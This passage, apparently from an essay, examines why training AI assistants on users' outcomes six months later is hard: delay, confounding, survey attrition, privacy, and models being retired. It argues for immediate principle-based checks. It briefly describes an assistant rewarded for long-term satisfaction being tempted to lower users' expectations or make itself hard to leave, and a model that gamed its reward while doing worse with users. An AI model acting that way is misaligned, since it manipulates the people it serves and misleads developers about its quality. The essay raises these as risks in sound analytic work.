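| *Learning to Remember* | Parts of a long text | Correct answers to later questions | End of the text | None live |
| *Mem-α* | Chunks of text | Correct answers, plus checks on the memory | End of the text | None live |
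| Fei and colleagues | A chunk and related memories | Facts that later answers recover | Up to five chunks | None live |
| Liang and colleagues | A customer's questions and a product list | A rating after a simulated purchase | One simulated purchase | Simulated; 200 people in the test |
| Xia and colleagues | Past recommendations and reactions | Discounted clicks or ratings | End of one simulated session | Simulated from logs |

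None of these methods changes a model's weights because of what happened to a real person weeks later.

### Waiting for real people

The simplest obstacle is delay. Judging from their training data and batch size, Fei and colleagues ran roughly 400 rounds of training, each using memories written by the latest version of the model. If each round had to wait six months for its results, training would take about 200 years. A developer could instead collect results from many users at once and make a few large updates, but the model would then learn mostly from replies written by an older version of itself.

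Other events in the user's life also affect the result. The loan user may get a pay rise, lose a job or inherit a car. Events unrelated to the assistant's replies don't bias training, but they make the effect of those replies hard to detect. Suppose a developer scores people's finances from 0 to 100, the scores have a standard deviation of 20, and a better assistant adds one point. A comparison would need about 3,100 people in each group to bring the margin of error down to one point, since 1.96 × √(2 × 20² / 3,100) ≈ 1. Even then, it would show only that one version was better, not which replies were responsible.

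Confounding biases training if the developer uses old records to predict outcomes and then trains on the predictions. An assistant may give its most cautious advice to people who are already in trouble. Those people will tend to end up worse off, and a careless analyst would conclude that caution does harm. Randomly assigning people to versions of the assistant avoids this bias, but some people may then get a worse version. Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes partly because it is ethically difficult to expose real people to real consequences.

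Long-term outcomes are also hard to measure because users leave. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, fewer than two in five of the people who enrolled finished, even though researchers asked them to stay. Suppose version A serves 800 of 1,000 users well and version B only 700, and half of the well-served users of each version answer a survey six months later. Of the badly served users, 10 per cent answer for version A but only 5 per cent for version B, because version B annoys people more. About 95 per cent of version A's respondents and 96 per cent of version B's would then be well-served users, so the survey would make version B look slightly better even though it served fewer people well.

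| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users served well | 800 | 700 |
| Satisfied replies to the survey | 400 | 350 |
| Dissatisfied replies to the survey | 20 | 15 |
| Satisfaction in the survey | 95.2% | 95.9% |

On these invented figures, the worse version looks better because it drove away more of the people who would have complained. Counting everyone who left as a failure would also be wrong, since some will have got what they needed.

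Long-term training also requires more personal data than any of the methods in the table. The developer would have to link months of sessions to one person and then find out what happened to them, perhaps from a bank or a doctor. The sessions will also include information about partners and colleagues who never consented. Users who consent may differ from those who refuse, so a model trained on their histories could suit them better than everyone else. Hao and colleagues warn that even their small user vectors create a risk of profiling, and want the vectors to have the same access and deletion rules as the conversations.

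If the user deletes the March chat, the developer also loses the text needed to calculate that reply's term in the policy gradient. Deleting the chat after training has used it doesn't reverse the change in the weights.

### A result that arrives after the model has gone

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and planned to remove it from ChatGPT on 14 October, according to El Balad's *وداعًا GPT-5.5.. أوبن إيه آي تحدد موعد إيقاف النموذج وتطالب المستخدمين بالانتقال* (2026). That is 174 days, so a user who got advice on launch day would have reached the six-month mark on 23 October, nine days after the planned removal. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* gives the same removal date. Both articles describe the plan in advance, so neither shows that OpenAI kept to it.

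GPT-5.5 isn't unusual. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after making it the default. Only replies from about its first week could have had a six-month outcome before the retirement.

One history can also contain replies from several models, as in the loan example with models A and B. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT in June 2026, existing chats continued on the matching version of GPT-5.5 (Tech Dev Notes, *ChatGPT Web*, 2026). The policy gradient above assumes that the same weights θ produced every reply, which is false for such a history.

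OpenAI planned to keep GPT-5.5 available to developers through its programming interface, and a company can go on training a model it has withdrawn from its app. But that wouldn't help people who now talk to the successor. A developer can train a new model on the old histories by weighting each one according to how much more or less likely the new model would have been to write the same replies. These differences multiply with each reply. Over 300 replies, the weight is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, if the new model is 1 per cent less likely to write each one, and about 20 if it is 1 per cent more likely. Two real models differ by far more than that, so a handful of histories would dominate the training and the rest would have almost no effect.

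The results are more useful for training a separate model to recognise which kinds of conversation tend to lead to good outcomes, since that model can score replies from any assistant. It would have the same problems with confounding and missing users, and the developer would still have to check that its predictions held for a new assistant.

### Whether training needs long-term feedback at all

A developer might reasonably decide to do without this kind of training. Much of what makes an assistant trustworthy over six months is visible in a single reply, such as whether it admits uncertainty, discloses a fee, asks what the user means by "another loan" or makes the tool call that a promise depends on. The developer can require all of this in written principles, and a judge can check it immediately.

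Results from hindsight training give this view some support. Liang and colleagues trained their models only on shopping conversations, but the hindsight version also did better on general tests of truthfulness and invented facts. The version trained on immediate ratings did slightly worse than the original model on several of these tests. This suggests that a short signal can improve behaviour well outside the situation it came from if it rewards the right thing.

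Rewarding a model for a user's satisfaction after six months also creates an incentive to influence that user throughout those months. The model could give better advice, but it could also lower the user's expectations or make itself hard to leave. A rule against hiding fees creates no such incentive. Principles with immediate checks would be the better way to train an assistant in honesty, disclosure and making only promises it can keep, even if long-term data were easy to collect.

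They work less well when the harm or benefit depends on the combined effect of many replies. A lonely user asks for reassurance every evening, and each kind, sensible reply passes the check. After 150 evenings the user may be calmer, or may have stopped phoning friends. No single reply shows which, and a principle such as "encourage other relationships" doesn't settle whether to do so once a week or once a month. The same problem arises in deciding how often to remind someone about a savings goal, or how soon after a crisis to ask how they are.

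Answering such questions requires long records, though far fewer than training on them would. A developer could train two versions of an assistant with different rules for reminders, randomly assign them to several thousand consenting users, and follow everyone for six months, including those who stop using the product. The developer would have to measure missed warnings, reliance on wrong advice and time spent with other people, as well as satisfaction. It could then decide which rule to keep without working out how much each of hundreds of replies contributed to the outcome.

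The immediate checks need the same kind of validation. Mehri and colleagues' coverage score is useful only if assistants that score higher need fewer corrections from real people months later, and a judge's view of a "healthy" reply is useful only if people who receive such replies end up less dependent. A check validated on one model may also stop working once developers train the next one to pass it, as Meta found when a model that beat its predecessor on the reward did worse with users. A six-month study begun on the day GPT-5.5 came out would have finished too late to be much use in evaluating GPT-5.5, but it could have shown whether the checks used to train its successor measured the right things.
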